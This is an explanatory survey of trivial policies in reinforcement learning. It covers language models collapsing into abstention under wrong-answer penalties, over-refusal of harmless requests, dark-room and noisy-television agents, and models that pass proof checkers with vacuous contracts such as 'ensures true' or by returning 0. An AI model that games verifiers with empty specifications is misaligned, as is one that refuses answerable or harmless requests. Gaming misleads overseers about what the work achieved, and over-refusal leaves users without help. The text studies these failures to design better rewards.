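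(r − r/G) / (|r|√(G − 1)/G) = ±√(G − 1).

The size of r cancels, leaving only its sign. In a group of eight, a correct answer has an advantage of +2.65 and a wrong one −2.65, although the designer set their rewards to +1 and −4.5. The average advantage of answering is then proportional to q − (1 − q) = 2q − 1, which is positive whenever q is above 1/2. Answering a question with 70% accuracy has an expected reward of −0.65 but an average advantage of +1.06. Training therefore encourages answers to every question with accuracy between 0.5 and 0.82, including some of the unreliable answers that the penalty was meant to remove.

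This happens only when answers are rarer than about one per group. When they are more common, the push has the intended sign and reduces the answer rate. For questions between 0.5 and 0.82, the answer rate can therefore settle at roughly 1/G, which depends on the group size and not on the penalty. For questions below 0.5, the model still drifts towards not answering.

Some training methods discard groups in which every attempt abstains and sample new ones. Che and colleagues prove that this doesn't change the expected update from the reward per sampled attempt, so it does not prevent the collapse into abstention.

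### The collapse in real models

Che and colleagues tested their account on Qwen2.5, a predecessor of Qwen3, using short trivia questions and λ = 4.5. The training set resembled the example above, with estimated accuracy of 0.15 to 0.35 on 80% of the questions and at least 0.90 on the other 20%. The model first had to output one of two symbols, for answering or refusing. The researchers computed advantages without dividing by the standard deviation, so group normalization could not have caused the result.

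They trained the 1.5-billion-parameter model three times and tracked 500 easy questions held out of training. The median probability of answering fell from 1.000 to 0.008 or less within ten training steps, and to 0.00002 or less by step 8,000. When forced to answer, the model was still right 94% to 97% of the time throughout training. In each run, its accuracy when forced to answer stayed reliably above the 0.82 threshold at every check on at least 432 of the 500 questions.

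A control experiment removed the reward signal from the hard questions and left everything else, including the anchor, unchanged. The median probability of answering the easy questions stayed at 1.000 in all three runs. The penalties on hard questions had therefore caused the model to stop answering easy ones. At the end of the collapsed runs, the reward gradient was exactly zero and the anchor's gradient was below 2 × 10⁻¹⁰, whereas the control's reward gradient had a magnitude of 108.

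The 7-billion-parameter model was more cautious from the start. Given the option to abstain, it answered only 51% of the questions it could answer, compared with 91% without the option. Its probability of answering still fell to near 0.0001 within ten steps and stayed there for about 6,000 steps. It recovered sometime between steps 6,300 and 7,950. The median probability returned to 1.0 but the mean only to 0.65, so the model still often refused a minority of the questions. In the control run, the median reached 0.93 by step ten.

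The late recovery fits the theory, but Che and colleagues trained the larger model only once in each condition. Both models come from the same family, and the researchers built the training sets so that answering everything would lose points. They also gave refusal its own symbol, so a model that refuses in ordinary sentences might behave differently. Their mathematics leaves out several features of commercial training, such as limits on the size of each update.

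Losing points on average is common, at least on hard tests. Che and colleagues cite AA-Omniscience, a benchmark that gives +1 for a correct answer, −1 for a wrong one and 0 for a refusal. When it was launched in 2025, only three of more than 36 leading models scored above zero. The others would have done at least as well by refusing every question. Two published projects trained models with the same penalty of 1 and reduced made-up answers without runaway refusal. Che and colleagues suggest that answering every question may not have lost points in those projects, because the developers had selected their questions or supplied relevant documents. With λ = 1, the intended threshold is already 1/2, so group normalization does not move it.

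### Answer first, abstain later

The repair that Che and colleagues propose is to make the model answer every question during training and report a confidence c between 0 and 1. The developer applies the threshold only at deployment, withholding answers whose confidence is below λ/(1 + λ). The training reward is

α × Y + 1 − (Y − c)²,

where Y is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. If the model is right with probability q, the expected reward changes with c at a rate of 2(q − c). The best report is therefore c = q, and the push towards it does not contain the vanishing factor p(1 − p).

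The first term is necessary because the confidence score alone has a trivial solution. With α = 0, a model that gives a deliberately wrong answer and reports zero confidence earns 1, the maximum. A model that tries, is right 30% of the time and reports 0.3 earns 0.79 on average. Che and colleagues therefore require α to be above 1. With α = 2, the value they used, the model that tries earns 1.39 on average, while the one that answers wrongly on purpose still earns 1.

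With the 1.5-billion-parameter model, the share of questions that cleared the threshold rose from 0.47 to about 0.8, and accuracy rose from 0.43 to 0.69. In the single run with the larger model, the final figures were 0.98 and 0.94. A small added component read the confidence from the model's internal state, and the model was not asked to state it in words. This component was the weak point for the smaller model, because at first it passed fewer than half of a set of questions that the model got right more than 90% of the time.

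*Knowing When to Quit* (Davidov, Cohen and colleagues, 2026) also separates estimating confidence from deciding to abstain. A small network added to a trained model estimates, as the model writes, the probability that its final answer will be correct. The system stops the model when this estimate falls below a threshold. On a hard mathematics benchmark, the model Phi-3 was right 16% of the time when it answered everything. When the system withheld 90% of its answers, 64% of the rest were correct, compared with 34% under the baseline methods. The model keeps its ability to answer, so a developer who finds the system too cautious can lower the threshold without retraining the model.

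Stating the confidence threshold in the question, as Kalai and colleagues propose, also needs no retraining, but the model has to apply it. *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026) measured how Gemma 27B does this. With no stated threshold, the model tended to abstain when its confidence fell below about 39%. Given an explicit threshold, it adjusted, but it weighted its own confidence only about two-thirds as heavily as the threshold.

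### Refusing everything is harmless

Refusing every question scores slightly less than the best policy when training penalizes wrong answers, as long as the model can answer some questions reliably. But if training rewards only harmlessness, refusing everything earns the maximum reward, because a refusal gives nobody dangerous information. Blanket refusal is then a trivial policy in the strict sense, and developers have to reward helpfulness as well to exclude it.

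The milder failure is over-refusal, in which a model rejects harmless requests that resemble harmful ones. *Discern Truth from Falsehood* (2026) gives the example "How to kill a python process", a routine question about stopping a computer program. Kim and Kim (2026), in *Refuse without Refusal*, attribute some of these errors to the stock refusal sentences in training examples, which lead models to rely on superficial cues. Training only on the explanations that accompany the refusals reduced false refusals while keeping a similar level of safety. As in the work of Che and colleagues, training on one kind of request makes the model refuse another, but this is only an analogy because they studied refusals based on low confidence.

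Adding a filter that blocks unsafe replies makes over-refusal worse. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025) measured this in *The Alignment Waltz* with an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, using harmless prompts that models tend to refuse and attacks designed to elicit harmful replies. They also trained the model with a joint reward of 1 for replies that are neither unsafe nor unnecessary refusals, and 0 for all others.

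| System | Unsafe replies to attacks | Refusals of harmless prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 26.5% | 25.7% |
| Original model with filter | 9.0% | 29.8% |
| Model trained with joint reward | 12.2% | 8.6% |
| Model trained with joint reward, with filter | 5.3% | 14.9% |
| Two models trained together | 3.7% | 7.6% |

The joint reward reduced both kinds of error, whereas the filter reduced one and increased the other. In the last row, a second model reviews each reply and suggests a revision when it finds a problem. The second model's explanations seem to matter, because the original model still refused 16.6% of the harmless prompts when the researchers gave it the correct verdict on its reply in a stock sentence.

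A joint reward rules out refusing everything only if the training set contains enough harmless prompts. Refusing everything earns 1 on each harmful prompt and 0 on each harmless one, so its average reward equals the share of harmful prompts. A model that handles 90% of both kinds correctly averages 0.9, so refusing everything would earn more if over 90% of the prompts were harmful.

*From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah et al., 2025) describes how OpenAI trained GPT-5 with a reward that multiplies a safety score by a helpfulness score, both between 0 and 1. A perfectly safe but completely unhelpful reply earns 1 × 0 = 0, whereas adding the scores would give it 1. When the model cannot safely do what the user asks, it can still earn reward by explaining why and offering a safe alternative. Multiplying the scores excludes blanket refusal only if the helpfulness grader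 gives empty refusals a low score.

The researchers trained two otherwise matched models, one with this method and one to refuse unsafe requests. Human reviewers rated 90% of the first model's replies safe, compared with 87% for the second. They found the first model's reply more helpful in 53% of pairs and the second's in 30%, and the rest were ties. Automatic grading showed the largest gain in helpfulness on malicious requests, but part of that gain comes from the scale, which gives a bare refusal 1 out of 4 and a refusal with safety advice 2. The human comparison is stronger evidence because the reviewers did not use that scale and judged safety without seeing OpenAI's policy.

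Other researchers use separate rewards for different kinds of prompts. *Reasoning as an Adaptive Defense for Safety* (2025) rewards safety on harmful prompts and task completion on harmless and ambiguous ones. Kim and Kumar (2026), in *Addressing Over-Refusal in LLMs with Competing Rewards*, keep this mixture "to prevent collapse into strict refusals" and add a reward for reasoning that considers harmful possibilities before a safe final answer. They expect a model that has thought through the harmful reading of a request to be better at recognizing a harmless one.

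On a combined measure of safety and compliance, their 1.5-billion-parameter model scored 0.930, compared with 0.892 for a version trained without the reasoning reward. Both versions trained on harmless prompts, so the difference does not show how much the mixture helped. A model can also score fairly well on this measure by refusing every prompt. The measure is the quadratic mean of the two rates, so perfect safety with no compliance would score √((1² + 0²)/2) ≈ 0.71. A score of 0.930, however, requires the model to comply with at least 85% of the harmless prompts.

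## Does an agent that minimises surprise stay in a dark room?

In intrinsic motivation, an agent computes a reward from its own observations, without anyone scoring its work. One example is Whidden's reward for new screens in *Pokémon Red*, which his agent collected by watching flowers. A much-debated alternative is to reward the agent for avoiding surprise.

The surprise of an observation is −log p(observation), where p is the probability that the agent's model assigned to it beforehand. With logarithms to base 2, the unit is the bit. An observation with a probability of 1 has a surprise of 0 bits, and one with a probability of 1/4 has a surprise of 2 bits.

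Suppose an agent can stay in either of two rooms. One is dark and always looks the same. The other has a window onto a street, with four equally likely views. Once the agent has learned these probabilities, its surprise per step is −log₂ 1 = 0 bits in the dark room and −log₂ ¼ = 2 bits at the window. If the reward is minus the surprise and the discount factor γ is 0.9, the return is 0 for staying in the dark and −2/(1 − 0.9) = −20 for staying at the window. Surprise is never negative, so no policy can have a return above 0, and staying in the dark is optimal. An agent at the window should leave for the dark room even if the doorway is unfamiliar and crossing it has a one-time surprise of 5 bits.

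### The dark-room dispute

This reasoning is a standard objection to the free-energy principle, the neuroscientist Karl Friston's theory of living things. The principle holds that organisms survive by minimising free energy, a quantity that is never smaller than their surprise. A related theory, predictive processing, holds that the mind's core aim is to minimise errors in its predictions. Yet animals do not generally find a dark corner and stay there.

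In *Free-Energy Minimization and the Dark-Room Problem* (2012), Friston, Thornton and Clark debate the objection as a physicist, an information theorist and a philosopher. Thornton, the information theorist, asks where the probabilities used to measure surprise come from. If they are the frequencies of raw sensory data, an agent should go to the nearest dark room and never move again. If the agent may interpret the data in any way, the problem disappears, but the theory then seems true by definition.

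Friston replies that the relevant quantity for an organism is H(s | m), its average surprise given its own model m. A dark room instead minimises H(s), the average surprise of someone who knows only how often each sensation occurs. An animal whose model predicts a rich, stimulating environment will find the dark room surprising and leave, but cave-dwelling species have evolved to expect the dark. *Exploration, novelty, surprise, and free energy minimization* adds that some of these expectations may be innate, such as an aversion to low blood sugar or dehydration.

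Suppose the agent's model gives darkness a probability of 0.01 and each of the four street views 0.2475. A step in the dark now has a surprise of 6.6 bits, compared with 2.0 at the window, so the agent leaves the dark room. If the model gives darkness a probability q and divides the rest equally among the four views, the agent prefers the window whenever q is below 0.2. The agent's choice between the same two rooms therefore depends only on q.

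The probability the model assigns to darkness also has to stay low as the agent learns. Suppose the initial model is equivalent to 100 past observations, one of them dark, and the agent adds each new observation to the counts. After 24 steps in the dark, the count for darkness is 25, compared with 24.75 for each street view. Darkness is now less surprising than any street view, so the agent has no reason to leave.

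Thornton also imagines camera robots meant to film a football match. All of them minimise surprise, but each has a different model. When a pink blob appears in the picture, one robot does nothing because its model treats blobs as normal. Another finds plain pink areas improbable and wanders off until it finds a tartan flag to look at. A third recognises a pink elephant on the pitch and flees. Friston answers that evolution, or the robots' designer, would select the model with the lowest average free energy. Clark objects that someone must first specify the robots' job and the period over which to average. His objection seems right, because the idle robot's surprise is already very low, so only a separate requirement for good footage would rule it out.

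Sun and Firestone (2020) revived the objection in *The Dark Room Problem*. They argue that hunger alone would not make a prediction-error minimiser leave, because hunger in a dark room is easy to predict. They quote the philosopher Colin Klein: "I will get more and more hungry, and then die". An agent that predicts it will drink when thirsty can remove the error by drinking or by changing the prediction. If the agent could not revise such predictions, it would not behave like people, who revise them when they fast.

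Sun and Firestone mainly object that predictions about oneself can explain anything. If people leave dark rooms because they predict that they will not linger there, one could equally say that people dance because they predict that they will not stay still. Sun and Firestone compare such explanations to the psychologist B. F. Skinner's claim that people talk to themselves because they find it reinforcing. The linguist Noam Chomsky replied that Skinner's explanation was either false or empty.

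In one of two replies, *Controlled Optimism*, Van de Cruys, Friston and Clark (2020) argue that organisms are innately highly confident in some optimistic predictions, such as that their glucose levels will be adequate. They also argue that confidence determines whether an organism acts to fulfil a prediction or revises it, and that in a hunger striker, social expectations temporarily outweigh bodily ones. They consider the theory testable because, once a researcher has specified the organism, its initial expectations and its surroundings, all the organism's behaviour must follow from minimising long-term prediction error.

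Seth, Millidge and colleagues (2020) argue instead in *Curious Inferences* that an agent minimising expected free energy over a long period leaves the room because it benefits from learning about the world now, even if this raises its prediction error for a while. They concede that the approach may not explain roller-coaster riding or poetry reading in detail, and describe the free-energy principle as a framework rather than a testable hypothesis.

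Sun and Firestone, in *Optimism and Pessimism in the Predictive Brain*, respond by imagining a dark room with a drip and a thermostat that keep the body in perfect condition, and they doubt that anyone would stay. Optimistic predictions of seeing friends or going on hikes might explain why people leave, but what counts as optimistic depends on what a person desires, and predictive processing was meant to do without desires. Pessimistic predictions are also a problem, because someone who expects to drink too much may ask friends to intervene, whereas a self-fulfilling prediction would make that person drink. The appeal to the long term does not specify whether the relevant period is a day or a lifetime.

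*The Universal Optimism of the Self-Evidencing Mind* accepts Friston's original answer but rejects the appeal to optimism. An agent that seeks out dark rooms also expects to end up in its characteristic states, so by this standard it is as optimistic as one that leaves.

Friston's answer is mathematically sound. Minimising surprise relative to a fixed model need not lead to a dark room. Sun and Firestone are also right that the model then does the explaining, and for an artificial agent this can be made exact. Take any reward function r over a finite set of observations and define

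p(o) = e^r(o) / Z,

where Z makes the probabilities add up to 1. With natural logarithms, log p(o) = r(o) − log Z. If the agent cannot end the episode early, the constant log Z lowers every policy's return equally, so minimising surprise relative to this p is the same task as maximising r. A trivial solution to r is also a trivial solution to the surprise objective.

Working systems do specify tasks through such a distribution. In *Free Energy Projective Simulation (FEPS)*, Pazem, Krumm and colleagues (2024) built agents that plan by minimising expected free energy, and specified their tasks by assigning high probability to a target observation. Evolution may explain where an animal's expectations come from, since animals that starve in the dark leave no descendants. A robot that needs no food gets its expectations from its designer, who has to use them, instead of a reward, to specify the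 task.

### When the surroundings will not keep still

Even an agent without built-in expectations can learn useful behaviour by minimising surprise if its surroundings keep disturbing it. *SMiRL* (Berseth, Geng and colleagues, 2019) gave agents a reward of log p(s) for each state s, with p estimated from the states seen earlier in the same episode. The agents also observed the current estimate of p, so they could plan how their actions would change which states were familiar.

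In the game *Tetris*, falling blocks pile up in new patterns unless the player clears rows, which keeps the board familiar. After training, the surprise-minimising agent played almost perfectly and never lost, matching an agent trained on the game's penalty for losing. Other surprise-minimising agents learned to dodge fireballs in the shooting game *Doom*, and a simulated humanoid learned to brace itself at the edge of a cliff. By contrast, agents trained to seek novelty stacked *Tetris* blocks in ever more varied patterns and, in the humanoid task, jumped off the cliff.

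Berseth and colleagues chose these environments because they were unstable, and failure in them also tends to look unusual. They warn that in static environments their method "may trivially find low entropy policies", where entropy means average surprise. They also propose measuring stability by training one agent to minimise surprise and another to seek novelty, subtracting a random agent's entropy from each agent's entropy, and adding the two differences. The sum is negative if the surprise minimiser lowers entropy more than the novelty seeker raises it. It was −10.4 for *Tetris* and +14.3 for the Atari game *Berzerk*. The measure indicates where surprise minimisation is likely to require skill, but a designer has to train both agents to calculate it.

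Hugessen, Creus Castanyer and colleagues (2024) made a direct comparison in *Surprise-Adaptive Intrinsic Motivation for Unsupervised Reinforcement Learning*. They trained agents in a static maze with an exit and on a map where butterflies moved at random, without rewarding success at either task.

| Reward | Static maze | Butterflies |
|---|---|---|
| For low surprise | Stood still | Caught butterflies |
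| For high surprise | Found the exit | Avoided butterflies |

On the butterfly map, an idle agent keeps seeing new arrangements of butterflies, and catching one lowers later surprise by removing a source of change. In the maze, nothing changes while the agent stands still, so its surprise falls towards zero as its estimate adapts. Standing still is therefore a trivial policy in the maze, rather than a failure to learn, but the same formula has no such policy on the butterfly map. Whether an intrinsic objective has a trivial policy depends on the environment as well as the formula.

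Hugessen and colleagues also built an agent that chooses between the two rewards at the start of each episode. It learns to favour whichever one moves its entropy further from that of a random agent. This worked in the maze, where seeking surprise raised entropy much more than standing still lowered it. But on the smaller butterfly map, both rewards changed entropy by about the same amount, so the signal barely favoured catching butterflies.

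### Noise and switches

Rewarding an agent for surprise can also make it stay in one place, which researchers call the noisy-television problem. If a television shows one of 16 equally likely pictures on each step, each picture still has a surprise of −log₂(1/16) = 4 bits after the agent has learned the probabilities. With a discount factor of 0.9, watching forever gives a return of 4/(1 − 0.9) = 40. An unexplored corridor is surprising only until the agent has learned what it looks like.

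Furutanpey and Dustdar (2026), in *Principled Direction-Free Intrinsic Motivation through Model-Free Epistemic Free-Energy Estimators*, propose rewarding only the surprise that learning can remove. From the agent's surprise, they subtract the surprise that would remain if it knew exactly how its environment worked, which for the television gives 4 − 4 = 0. They also penalise randomness, so that the agent prefers predictable outcomes once it has finished learning. They intend this single reward to suit both the maze and the butterflies. In a static maze, though, both terms of the ideal formula become zero once the agent knows the layout, so standing still is then as good as any other policy.

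The remedy also depends on what the agent learns about. In *Intrinsic Motivation in Reinforcement Learning*, Belikov (2026) considers a reward for information about the current state of the world. An agent with this reward could roll a fair die forever, because each roll gives it log₂ 6 ≈ 2.6 bits about how the die landed, even though it learns nothing new about dice.

Another approach is to reward control. Empowerment, as Aubret, Matignon and Hassas (2019), in *A survey on intrinsic motivation in reinforcement learning*, explain, measures how much an agent's actions can determine its later observations. For a single step, it is the largest value of

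H(S′ | s) − H(S′ | A, s)

that the agent can achieve by varying how it chooses its action A in state s. The first term is the uncertainty about the next state S′ before anyone knows the action, and the second is the uncertainty that remains afterwards. The television has an empowerment of 4 − 4 = 0, because the agent cannot affect the pictures. A switch with 16 settings has an empowerment of 4 − 0 = 4 bits, because the agent can choose any setting and know the result. An open grid cell with four exits offers only 2 bits. Belikov therefore warns that an empowered agent may keep operating a switch and do nothing else.

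The table gives the reward per step in bits once the agent knows all the probabilities. The values hold if actions have no effect in the dark room and the agent sets the switch at random. Prediction error here means the surprise left after accounting for the agent's own action.

| Reward for | Dark room | Television | Switch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low surprise | 0 | −4 | −4 |
| Prediction error | 0 | 4 | 0 |
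| Empowerment | 0 | 0 | 4 |

### Making the agent leave

Belikov doubts that any change to the agent's reward can solve this problem for information-based objectives, and proposes changing the environment so that every action uses energy and an agent low on energy loses precise control of its movements. At the switch, this loss of control raises H(S′ | A, s) and so lowers empowerment. The agent has to find food or a charger to regain control, although neither eating nor charging is rewarded directly.

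Whether this makes the agent leave depends on how much it values the future. Suppose a full battery lasts 25 steps, the switch gives 4 bits per step, and an agent with an empty battery earns nothing from then on. With γ = 0.9, staying until the battery runs out returns 37.1. If each trip to the charger and back takes five of the 25 steps and earns nothing, recharging forever returns 37.9. If the trip takes ten steps, recharging returns only 34.2, so the best policy is to stay at the switch. With γ = 0.99, recharging is better even when the trip takes ten steps, returning 252 compared with 89 for staying.

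Even then, the agent only alternates between the switch and the charger. It cannot stay in one place, but it does useful work only if obtaining energy requires it. Giving it several bodily needs that are met in different places would leave less time for the switch. Energy needs also do not affect a surprise minimiser in the dark room if lying still uses no energy. Even if it does, losing control of its movements matters little to an agent that does not move.

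Other agents might disturb the switch or compete for it, so Belikov suggests that a shared environment may sometimes be enough. This fails if the others behave predictably or if each agent keeps to its own switch. Two agents could also get high empowerment by exchanging meaningless messages, if each reliably answers the other. Belikov has outlined tests of the energy proposal in a world of predators and prey, with a controllable toy and a source of noise as temptations. To check whether the need for energy is what changes the agents' behaviour, one planned comparison removes the effect of low energy on movement, and another replaces fleeing prey with stationary food.

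## What does a model learn when a proof checker supplies the reward?

A proof checker accepts a mathematical argument only if every step is valid. This makes it an attractive source of reward for language models that write programs, because code that only looks right or passes a few tests gets no reward. But the model can still find a trivial solution if the statement it has to prove is weak.

### Contracts and proofs

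That statement comes from a contract, which consists of a precondition on the program's inputs and a postcondition on its output. *VERINA* (Ye, Yan and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark of 189 programming tasks, gives the example of a program that removes the element at position k from a list, counting from zero. The precondition is that k is smaller than the length of the list. The postcondition is that the result is one element shorter, the elements before position k are unchanged, and every later element has moved one place to the left. A program meets the contract if its output satisfies the postcondition for every input that satisfies the precondition.

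The programming language Dafny has a built-in verifier that turns a program and its contract into logical statements and passes them to an automatic solver. The programmer adds hints, such as a fact that stays true on every pass through a loop. In Lean, the programmer usually has to supply more of the proof, and the computer checks it. Either tool can give a model a reward of 1 for a verified program and 0 for anything else. *Re:Form* (Yan, Che et al., 2025) points out that Dafny's verifier sometimes fails to confirm a valid contract but never accepts an invalid one.

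Suppose a designer wants a program that sorts lists of numbers, and writes the postcondition that no element of the output is larger than the next one. A program that always returns an empty list meets this postcondition, because an empty list has no elements out of order. The proof is correct, so the program earns a reward of 1 without sorting anything.

The designer can rule out this solution by also requiring the output to contain the same elements as the input, each the same number of times. For the input [3, 1, 3], only [1, 3, 3] then meets the contract. If the contract required only the same set of values, it would also accept [1, 3]. Requiring both sorted order and matching counts leaves exactly one acceptable output for each input, so a program has to sort to meet the contract.

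### Weak contracts in the training data

In *Automating Formal Verification with Reinforcement Learning and Recursive Inference*, Tan (2026) trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model on 618 Dafny programming tasks and tested it on 265 others. Each task gave the model a description, a contract and an empty program to fill in. A program earned 1 if it verified, 0.1 if it compiled but did not verify, and 0 otherwise. Programs also earned 0 if the model changed the contract or used a command that switches off verification.

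The average reward on the test tasks rose from 0.022 to a peak of 0.581. Because of the partial credit, between 53% and 58% of the programs verified at that peak. Tan read the model's answers to five test tasks, which the training run had saved at every check. The contract for one task, "Cowbell Packing", only required the result not to be negative, and the model returned 0. Another task asked for the remaining area of a farm, and the model called a helper function in the contract that already calculated it. Over training, the model added less and less code to these tasks, and its answers settled into short, repeated templates.

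Only the program that returns 0 is trivial in the strict sense. The program that calls the helper gives the right answer, so it would satisfy a user who wanted the area of the farm, but it defeats the aim of teaching the model to work out solutions for itself. Five tasks are too few to show how much of the 0.581 came from weak contracts.

Tan next asked another language model, Claude Opus 4.5, to rate each task in a larger collection for difficulty, for how faithfully the contract matched the description, and for how much of the solution it gave away. Filtering by these ratings left 1,149 of the 2,334 tasks. When Tan trained on these, the average test reward peaked at 0.247 and then fell to 0.097.

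Removing easy rewards also removes much of what the model can learn from. In Tan's training, as in Li and Shi's, the model learns nothing from a group of attempts that all receive the same reward. If the model solves a task 1% of the time, a group of eight attempts has only about an 8% chance (1 − 0.99⁸) of containing both a success and a failure. Under the weak contracts, the model had received frequent rewards, some of them for the wrong behaviour.

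In another experiment, a 30-billion-parameter model had up to four attempts at each filtered task and saw the verifier's error messages after each failure. By the end of training, it solved 31.1% of the test tasks. Tan compares this with the earlier 9.7%, but that was the smaller model's average reward at the end of training, after it had fallen from its peak. At their best checkpoints, the larger model scored 32.5% and the smaller one 24.7%. The models differed in size as well as in the number of attempts they had.

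The error messages seem to have helped little. Of 90 successful runs in the test logs, 87 succeeded on the first attempt. In the training logs, 558 runs began with a failure, and the model repaired only 14 of them. In 293, its later attempts shrank to empty or nearly empty edits. The partial reward of 0.1 for an empty program that compiled may have encouraged this, although two of the three empty edits in Tan's printed example did not compile.

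### Models that write their own contracts

Most existing code has no contract, so researchers also train models to write contracts for finished programs. The verifier then checks that the program meets the contract, so the model can pass by writing a trivial one. In Dafny, a postcondition begins with the word `ensures`, and every output satisfies `ensures true`, so any program that otherwise passes Dafny's checks will verify with it. The precondition `requires false` also works because it leaves no valid inputs to check, much as a response specification holds vacuously when no request arrives.

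Such contracts are useless to the rest of the software, because when one program calls another, Dafny checks the caller using only the called program's contract, not its code. *SpecRL* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a program that returns the largest number in a list. If its contract only requires the result to be at least as large as every element, then 100 is an acceptable answer for [3, 1, 4, 1, 5]. Dafny therefore cannot verify a caller that needs the result to be in the list, even though the called program's code is correct.

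Models write weak conditions even when no reward encourages them to. *Teaching Code LLMs to Reason with Intermediate Formal Specifications* (2026) tested models by prompting them to insert checks into correct programs. Qwen2.5-Coder-32B's checks scored 0.63 for holding on the correct program, but only 0.26 for catching deliberately altered versions of it.

Rewarding verification alone makes the problem worse. Yan and colleagues found that their models left out conditions that were hard to prove and wrote trivial ones such as `ensures -1.111 == -1.111`. They therefore also rewarded contracts that were at least as strong as a reference contract written by Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Such a contract had to accept every input that the reference accepted, and its postcondition had to imply the reference's on those inputs. The table gives the results for their 14-billion-parameter model.

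| Training | Contracts that verified | Contracts at least as strong as the reference |
|---|---|---|
| Examples only | 62.9% | 34.2% |
| Examples, then reward for verification | 92.6% | 37.3% |
| Examples, then reward for verification and strength | 85.9% | 55.3% |

The verification reward increased the share of verified contracts by 30 percentage points but the share of strong ones by only 3. Adding the strength reward lowered the verified share by about 7 points and raised the strong share by 18.

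Yan and colleagues give the example of a program that looks for a princess in a square grid. After training with the verification reward alone, the model wrote a contract that required little more than that each coordinate of the answer be at least −1 and smaller than the size of the grid. With the strength reward, the contract had two clauses: if both coordinates are −1, the grid contains no princess, and if neither is −1, the princess is at that position. Yan and colleagues call this contract strictly stronger than the reference. As printed, however, it also accepts the answer (−1, 5), which the reference rules out. Neither clause applies when only one coordinate is −1.

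### Testing a contract with wrong answers

Huang and colleagues replace the reference contract with tests. They run the program on a set of inputs, record its outputs, and have a language model propose wrong outputs for the same inputs. They define a contract's completeness as the share of these wrong outputs that it rejects. A contract earns 0.05 if the reward program can extract it from the model's reply, another 0.15 if it compiles and another 0.30 if it verifies. A verified contract then earns up to 0.50 more, in proportion to its completeness.

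They give four wrong answers for the program that finds the largest number: 14, 100 and 3 for the list [3, 1, 4, 1, 5], and 99 for the empty list, for which the program returns −1. The rewards for verified contracts are then as follows.

| Contract | Wrong answers rejected | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| The list is not empty, and the result is at least as large as every element | 1 of 4 | 0.625 |
| The result is at least as large as every element and, if the list is not empty, is one of them | 3 of 4 | 0.875 |
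| The same, and the result is −1 for an empty list | 4 of 4 | 1 |

By this formula, `ensures true` would receive 0.50, whereas a useful contract that compiled but did not verify would receive only 0.20. A model whose contracts often failed to verify could therefore get more reward by writing the trivial one. To prevent this, the researchers give obviously trivial contracts a reward of 0.

They tested a 7-billion-parameter model on 232 long programs not used in training. With the new reward, the model's average completeness was 24.3%, compared with 18.2% for a model trained only on examples and 17.6% for a version trained with a strength reward like that of Yan and colleagues. The share of programs for which at least one of eight contracts verified was 16.8% with the new reward, compared with 11.2% and 14.2% for the other two. The contracts written by the model trained with the new reward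 still accepted about three-quarters of the wrong answers.

In experiments with a smaller model, removing the reward for rejecting wrong answers lowered completeness from 22.2% to 19.1%. Removing the reward for verification instead raised completeness to 29.4%, but fewer contracts verified than before reinforcement learning began. Rejecting wrong answers has a trivial solution, because `ensures false` rejects every answer, including the right one. The model did not adopt this solution, but without the verification reward, nothing in the reward required its contracts to be true of the program.

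A reference contract can also be too weak to serve as a target. One program in the study searches a list for a name and returns true or false. Its reference contract required a match to exist whenever the program returned true but set no condition on returning false, so a program that always returned false would meet it. This contract rejected two of eight wrong answers. The model trained with the strength reward wrote a contract that also required the program to return true if the first item matched, and this contract rejected five. It was already stronger than the reference, so it received the full reward, and strengthening it further would not have raised that reward. The model trained on wrong answers wrote a contract that required the program to return true exactly when the list contained a match, and this contract rejected all eight.

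The tests are a limited substitute for a full comparison. Each program has only about ten to thirteen of them, so a contract can reject them all and still be too weak. The standard for the tests is also the program's own behaviour, so if the program has a bug, a contract with perfect completeness describes the bug.

### What a verified program guarantees

The proof checker made no mistake in any of these cases. A proof covers every input that the precondition allows, which no finite set of tests can do. But it establishes only what the contract requires, and a contract may require almost nothing.

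*Verified but Vacuous* (Vempaty, Sompalle and colleagues, 2026) measured this gap in programs written by Claude Opus 4.7 without further training. The paper distinguishes three failures and measures each only on programs that passed the earlier checks.

| Failure | Programs checked | Failure rate |
|---|---|---|
| The verifier rejects the program | All programs from a published Dafny method, on three Python benchmarks | 0.9% to 7.8% |
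| The contract does not refer to the separate specification | Those that verified | 97.3% to 98.1% |
| The program does not do what the user wanted | Verified programs from the researchers' own system, on two Rust benchmarks | 11.5% and 14.8% |

On HumanEval, a benchmark of short Python tasks, 94.7% of the verified programs had no postcondition. The likely cause is the method's prompt, which shows the model an example without one. The example puts the expected results in statements that Dafny assumes during verification and checks only when the program runs. Yet 92.6% of all the HumanEval programs passed the benchmark's standard tests. These tests, rather than the proofs, are the evidence that most of the code was right.

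The check for a reference to the specification tests only wording, so the 98% is not the share of contracts that are empty. The check rejects a useful postcondition written directly into the program, such as "the result is twice x", and accepts one that refers to a named condition that is always true.

Every verified program in the researchers' own system had to pass this check, but 124 of 1,080 on one Rust benchmark and 229 of 1,545 on the other still failed hidden tests. Possible causes include weak specifications, errors in the tests, and errors in the translation from Dafny to Rust. The researchers then examined the contracts of the 1,316 programs on the second benchmark that passed the hidden tests. Only 535 of these, about 35% of the 1,545 verified programs, passed checks that the precondition was equivalent to the reference and that the postcondition accepted right answers and rejected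 wrong ones.

*VerusEval* (Wang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) found a similar gap in Verus, a verifier for the Rust language. The study examined 13,716 programs with contracts that language models had written. Of those that verified, only 42.3% passed three further checks: that the contract was not trivial, that it handled sample inputs and outputs correctly, and that it was equivalent to a reference. One contract, for a program that returns a shortest list from a collection, required the result to have the right length but not to come from the collection, so for the lists [1, 2] and [3] it accepted [9]. The sorting contract that accepts an empty list has the same omission.

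Some of the disagreements came from errors in the reference contracts. Wang and colleagues flagged 61 of their 762 reference contracts as suspicious and, on review, judged 36 of those probably defective. After they repaired one by restoring a missing guarantee, 10 of the 11 generated contracts that had failed the comparison with it proved equivalent.

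## How do competing objectives rule out trivial policies?

In the contract for a sorting program, sorted order and matching elements are each easy to achieve alone, but only a program that sorts achieves both. The same principle works for agents. A designer chooses requirements that satisfy three conditions:

- The null policy fails at least one requirement.
- The easiest way of meeting each requirement alone fails at least one of the others.
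- Some policy meets them all.

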